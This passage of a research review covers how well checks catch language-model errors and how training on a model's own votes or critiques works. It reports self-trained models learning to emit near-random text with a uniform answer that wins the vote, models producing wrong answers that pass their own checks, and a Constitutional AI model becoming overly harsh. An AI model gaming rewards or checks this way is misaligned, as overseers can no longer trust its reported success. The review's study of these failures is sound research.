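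A model may also fail to fix an error that a check has found. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a particular number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the earlier formula for the effect of a review, an exact checker catches every wrong answer (*c* = 1) and raises no false alarms (*f* = 0), but the share of errors repaired (*r*) still depends on the model.

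Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher than those of three other small models when all four revised identical drafts, so differences in the first drafts don't explain these results. Many failed attempts repeated an earlier draft word for word. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged in response to program requests for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more.

### Tests by the author of the code

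Running code may not expose an error if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Suppose a specification says to round halves up, so that 2.5 becomes 3. Python's built-in rounding function turns 2.5 into 2. If a model wrongly believes that the function rounds halves up, it will use the function in its code but write a test that expects 3, so the test will fail and expose the error. If the model instead misreads the specification as asking for Python's usual rounding, its test will expect 2 and the wrong code will pass.

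In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models debug their own programs using either the benchmark's tests or ten tests the models had written. The models saw the details of each failed test. The table gives the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, before and after two rounds of debugging.

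| Model | First program | Debugged with benchmark tests | Debugged with own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

The models' own tests did harm because many had the wrong expected output, so correct programs failed and the models then changed them. About 90 percent of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59 percent of its test suites had no errors. If the errors had been spread randomly across tests, about 34 percent of suites would have had none, so the errors were concentrated on particular problems.

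The researchers also tried withholding the expected outputs, giving the models only a test input and the values of the program's variables as it ran, taken from the Python interpreter. All four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds on a harder set of competition problems, whereas only GPT-4o had improved when given the details of failed tests.

Seeing faulty code makes a model's tests worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had each model write tests for its own programs. Tests written later in the same conversation detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a new session from the task description alone. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to detect.

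The number of tests and the share of code they ran didn't explain the difference. Tests based on the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, which suggests that their expected outputs were more accurate. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same problem, where a model shown buggy code may treat the bug as intended behaviour and write a test that requires it.

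Starting a new session doesn't fix a misreading that the model would repeat. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the correct behaviour, yet their tests caught at most about 30 percent of faults in model-written code. According to *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), models that are better at writing code also tend to write better tests, so the models that most need checking are likely to write the weakest tests.

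Tests from other sources are more independent, but they can be incomplete. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports that model-written changes to open-source projects could pass the projects' own tests and still be wrong.

### Documents, proofs and people

A search can return the same misconception that caused the error. A model that wrongly claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis might search for "how knuckle cracking causes arthritis" and find a page that repeats the claim. Even if a page is accurate, the model still has to interpret it. Findeis and colleagues note that their system relies on the model's own judgment of the search results.

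Proof checkers such as Lean apply fixed logical rules, so a model's confidence in a step makes no difference. But they only check whether a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended claim. Suppose a model is asked to formalize the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it writes "for every such number *n*, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if both are prime, *p* + *q* = *n*". This is trivial to prove by setting both *p* and *q* to 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition isn't met, and the statement is true for every *n*. Lean would correctly accept this proof, although it doesn't show that any even number is the sum of two primes.

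*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes a system that compiles translated statements in Lean to check their syntax. The mistranslation above would also pass that check, so someone has to compare the translation's meaning with that of the original claim.

Human annotators also make mistakes. They called 18 percent of Findeis and colleagues' pairs of factual answers a tie and picked the right answer in 77 percent of the rest, less often than GPT-4o with search. Findeis and colleagues also cite research by Hosking and colleagues in which an assertive style affected people's judgments of whether a text was true. People who see a model's confident answer first may therefore judge less independently than people who work out the answer alone.

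### Resampling until an answer passes

If a check can reject wrong answers, a system can keep sampling answers from a model until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false acceptances limit the accuracy of this method, however many samples the system draws. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 10 percent of its attempts, and the tests accept every correct program and 10 percent of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, an average of 10 correct programs and 9 wrong ones pass. A program that passes therefore has a 10/19 chance, about 53 percent, of being correct, whether it comes from the first attempt or the thousandth.

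Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limited number of samples. If *g* is the chance that a sample is correct and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all, then

accuracy after *N* samples = (*g*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

In the example, *g* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.19.

| Samples | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Nothing passes | Correct with a perfect check |
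|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 65% |
| 20 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 88% |
| 100 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 100% |

A stronger model that is right 60 percent of the time would beat this ceiling with a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o on HumanEval, even with unlimited samples. They used the benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Proof checkers accept only valid proofs, so they don't impose such a ceiling as long as the formal statement is right.

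Extra attempts can also do harm if wrong answers have serious consequences. In the example, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 9 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If a wrong program does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, it is better not to try at all. On a benchmark, programs for the easy problems tend to pass first, and those that pass later, on harder problems, are more often wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison.

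Iyengar's later results seem to conflict with the finding about weaker models. On HumanEval, the original tests passed only 1.5 percent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, if a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 5 percent of its wrong programs pass, 31 percent of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 30 percent of its wrong programs pass, only 3 percent of its passing programs are wrong.

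Asking more language models to judge each answer raises the ceiling only if it increases the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, drawn from eight judge models. With 64 candidate answers, nine verdicts raised accuracy on GPQA by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, they made almost no difference, because at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

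Filtering can also reduce the success rate when there is only one attempt. On a set of real software bugs, an agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5 percent of the time. Submitting only the attempts a judge model approved lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no others to submit. Iyengar recommends measuring a check's error rates on a small marked sample before deciding how to use it, and measuring them again whenever the generator changes.

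### Outside evidence in a close vote

Running a program can also add an outside check to a panel of judges. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judge models from different developers judge 3,241 programs without running them. Shu then ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.3 percent, although its effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57.

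All of the gain came from the 16 percent of programs on which the judges split four to three, because changing one vote can reverse only a 4–3 decision. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 points. They also had more errors to correct, since the panel was wrong on 38 percent of them and on 14 percent of the rest.

In one case, a program had to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It used the correct formula, 18 × 10^(*n* − 2) for *n* above 1, but the panel rejected it by four votes to three. One judge justified its vote with a faulty derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the decision.

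Giving the tests only one vote wasted much of their value. Using the test result alone to settle every 4–3 split raised accuracy to 85.6 percent. Using it instead of the judges for every program gave 87.6 percent, better than any version of the panel.

The study may make outside checks look better than they usually are. Shu defined a correct program as one that passed all the tests, so running some of those tests could never reject a correct program. The judges rejected a third of the correct programs in close votes. The gain also doesn't prove that the tests were especially independent of the judges, because simulated checks with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors gained more on close votes, 14.6 points on average.

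Running the tests took about 49 milliseconds per program, compared with 5.7 seconds for a judge's verdict, so there was no need to limit them to close votes. An expert's time is more expensive, and reserving it for close votes would target the decisions most likely to be wrong, but it would miss the 370 of the panel's 569 errors that had a majority of at least five to two.

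## Training a model on its own votes and critiques

Programs can't check the answers to many questions, and marking answers by hand is expensive. A developer can still train a model on such questions by using the model's own votes as the answer key. A program samples several answers to each question and treats the most frequent one as correct. Samples that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded samples more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

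### What the reward does to a single question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how this training changes an answer distribution. If the most frequent answer has a probability *p*, a full round of training raises it to

new probability = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*),

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far the developer lets the model move in one round. The other answers shrink in proportion.

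The table applies this formula with *k* = 2 to two of the earlier made-up questions. The most likely answer is correct in one and wrong in the other, and the calculation assumes enough samples for that answer to win every vote.

| Rounds of training | Correct answer, where it leads | Wrong answer, where it leads | Correct answer, where it trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 67% | 27% |
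| 3 | 84% | 89% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 97% | 2% |

Average accuracy over the two questions rises from 40 to 49 percent, even though the model has almost stopped answering one of them correctly. A large vote would get one of the two right both before and after training. On the question the vote gets wrong, the samples no longer disagree, so a user loses the warning that disagreement would have given.

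A correct answer can also lose its lead by bad luck. If it leads a wrong answer by only 55 to 45 percent, even a vote over 41 samples sometimes picks the wrong one. Rewarding the wrong answer once with *k* = 2 raises its probability from 45 to 62 percent, and later votes will usually reward it again. More samples per vote reduce this risk. But a model's own samples generally can't show that its most likely answer is wrong, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

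### Test-time reinforcement learning

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without the answers. They drew 64 samples per question for the vote and used 32 of them for training. The table shows the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
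| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.2 points on average, compared with 23.8 for the Qwen model. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) later reported an average gain of 20.4 points for the same method across seven models and five benchmarks.

Some of the gain probably didn't come from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 percent of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy. Training on the easiest problems raised its accuracy on them to 71.2 percent and cut its average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have kept generating text until it reached the limit. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also note that Qwen models can improve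 even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

On AMC, single samples from the trained 1.5B model were over 20 points more accurate than a 16-sample vote from the model before training. The formula for a single question can't explain this gain, because under that formula the most common answer never changes.

Zuo and colleagues point out that most rewards can be right even when the majority answer is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct for 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. Suppose that out of 20 samples, 2 are correct, 3 share a wrong answer and 15 are wrong in different ways. The 15 scattered samples rightly get no reward, so 75 percent of the rewards are right. But only the three samples with the shared wrong answer earn a reward. The high share of correct rewards therefore doesn't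 explain how a wrong majority becomes a correct one.

### When reward and accuracy part

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers with training it on true ones. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about equally fast under both methods. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, the model trained on its own votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final performance of the model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped. It had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earned the full reward because identical answers always win the vote.

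He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence. Even with their most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training remained stable on 128 problems or fewer, but not on 512 or more. Zuo and colleagues may have seen large gains without a collapse partly because their test sets had at most 500 problems.

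Wrong majority answers seem to be the main cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped, and that training stabilised when the researchers excluded the wrong ones, which requires an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three less demanding ways: stopping training early, using a small set of marked problems to decide when; taking all the votes from the original model; and training only on the easiest third of the problems. None of these corrects a wrong majority answer. Votes from the original model, for example, preserve its systematic errors.

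Training can make a model worse at individual problems long before a collapse, and average accuracy can hide this. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training with three models. They classified 44.5 percent as solvable throughout, 0.7 percent as newly learned and 21.6 percent as degraded. On MATH-500, 53.8 percent of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them.

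Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Only 46.2 percent of problems didn't degrade, so Llama must still have answered some of the degraded ones correctly in some samples. But training also turned many random slips into systematic errors. Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately, the correct answer's share of the votes fell from about 58 percent early in training to almost zero in the final third.

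A developer can slow this down by adding a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that encouraging all answers alike doesn't change their ranking, so it can keep a correct answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a wrong one. On MATH-500, their bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct but lowered the accuracy of a single sample. This helps only if an outside check can later pick out the correct answer.

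### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can improve its accuracy even though it gives the model no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this is possible because a model can often rate a response more easily than it can find a good one. They use "sharpening" to mean training that makes a model reliably give the responses it already rates most highly.

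Their main analysis uses the simplest rating, which is the probability the original model assigns to a whole response. This probability is easy to compute, but finding the response with the highest one can require an enormous search, and greedy decoding may miss it. Training can remove the need for this search by making the model likely to give that response directly. They call a model sharpened if, on all but a small share *ε* of prompts, it gives the highest-rated response with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

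Sharpening by sampling works only if the highest-rated response turns up in the samples. If its probability is 1 percent, it appears about once in every 100 samples, so the number of samples needed depends on the average, across prompts, of one divided by that probability. One of the reinforcement learning methods for sharpening also requires the highest-rated response to be rated clearly above the second-highest.

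Under these conditions, the model learns to give its highest-rated response, but that response is correct only if correct responses get higher ratings. In one test, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct maths solutions than to its wrong ones. The original voting experiments found almost no such difference for PaLM-540B.

The choice of rating also determines what the model learns. In the earlier example, the most likely single chain ends in 14, but most samples end in 18. Sharpening towards the most likely response would teach the model to answer 14, whereas rewarding the majority answer would teach it to answer 18.

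He et al. trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement with a vote. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of its greedy answer, but whether that answer was right didn't change. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### How training on one question can correct another

All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so training on one question also changes its answers to others. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answers to them were wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

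Wilson and colleagues explain how this can happen. Training usually combines the rewards from many questions into one update of the weights. With 64 to 128 questions per update, they found that the rewards from a given question accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of a wrong majority answer therefore depends on whether it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong ones. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times the size of one, but in unrelated directions they add up to about ten times. The researchers found that the pushes from correct answers shared a direction, while those from wrong majority answers had almost no direction in common.

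They tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards and comparing the resulting update with one based on true answers. Their similarity is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Reversing 20 percent of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Another test reversed the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, and the similarity fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31 percent, the update pointed away from the correct direction.

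The shared update also corrected some systematic errors. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which it was deliberately trained on. After 20 steps of training on votes from other problems, it had a correct majority on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on true answers still helped more. It raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote across all of MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, while training on votes raised it to 77.2 percent. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similarly modest gains in vote accuracy, 2.4 to 3.3 points, from a method related to training on votes.

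Errors with a common cause should be harder to repair, and an experiment with charts fits this prediction. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on its own majority answers to questions about 250 charts. The model gave the wrong answer more consistently where the majority had already been wrong, notably on scatter plots, although the size of the effect varied. It also became less accurate on chart types left out of the training.

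### Critique against written principles

Training can reward a model for passing its own critique instead of for agreeing with a vote. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then check its own expression. Its accuracy kept rising and ended well above that of a model rewarded for confidence. After about 200 steps, the model's checks became less accurate for a while, apparently because it was learning to produce wrong answers that passed them, but their accuracy recovered. These checks require only simple arithmetic, while rules about how a model should behave are rarely so explicit.

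In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a model's critiques of its own replies, based on written principles, to produce training data. They started with a model trained to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful replies, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then picked one of 16 principles at random, asked the model how its reply violated it, and had the model rewrite the reply. After several rounds, they trained a model on the revised replies. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against a principle, and its choices were used as the reward for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles but didn't label which replies were harmful. Huang, Block and colleagues include this work among the self-training methods that their theory covers.

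Whether such a critique helps depends on why the reply broke the principle. Suppose a principle forbids sharing private information, and 20 out of 100 replies give someone's home address, which the model would classify as private if asked. Another 20 give a phone number from an old directory, which the model wrongly classifies as public. The addresses are slips, but the phone numbers are a systematic error, because the generator and critic misread the principle in the same way. If the critic flags 80 percent of the addresses and 5 percent of the phone numbers, and the revisions remove everything it flags, 4 addresses and 19 phone numbers remain. Training on the revised replies would then discourage the model from giving out addresses but reinforce its tendency to give out phone numbers.

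The 2022 results are good evidence that critique can remove lapses. A separate model trained on human judgments rated the responses more harmless after each round of revision, and the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. For the larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, so much of the improvement may have come from reminding the model of the principle.

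Evidence on shared misreadings is mostly indirect. Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made their model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. The model choosing between replies had evidently not penalised this enough, and the researchers then rewrote some of the principles. But the cause could have been a flaw in the reward rather than a misreading of the principles. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that a misreading would persist through training because it produces the same kind of error in many conversations, but they tested maths problems rather than principles.

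Neither study separated lapses from misreadings. To do that, people would have to decide independently what each principle requires in a set of difficult cases, then ask the model to judge those cases in new sessions. If the model judges a case correctly but breaks the principle in its own reply, the violation is a lapse. If it repeatedly misjudges the case, the violation is a misreading, and the same model is likely to approve it when critiquing the reply. Counting both kinds before and after training would show whether critique removes lapses, and whether it leaves misreadings in place or makes them more common.
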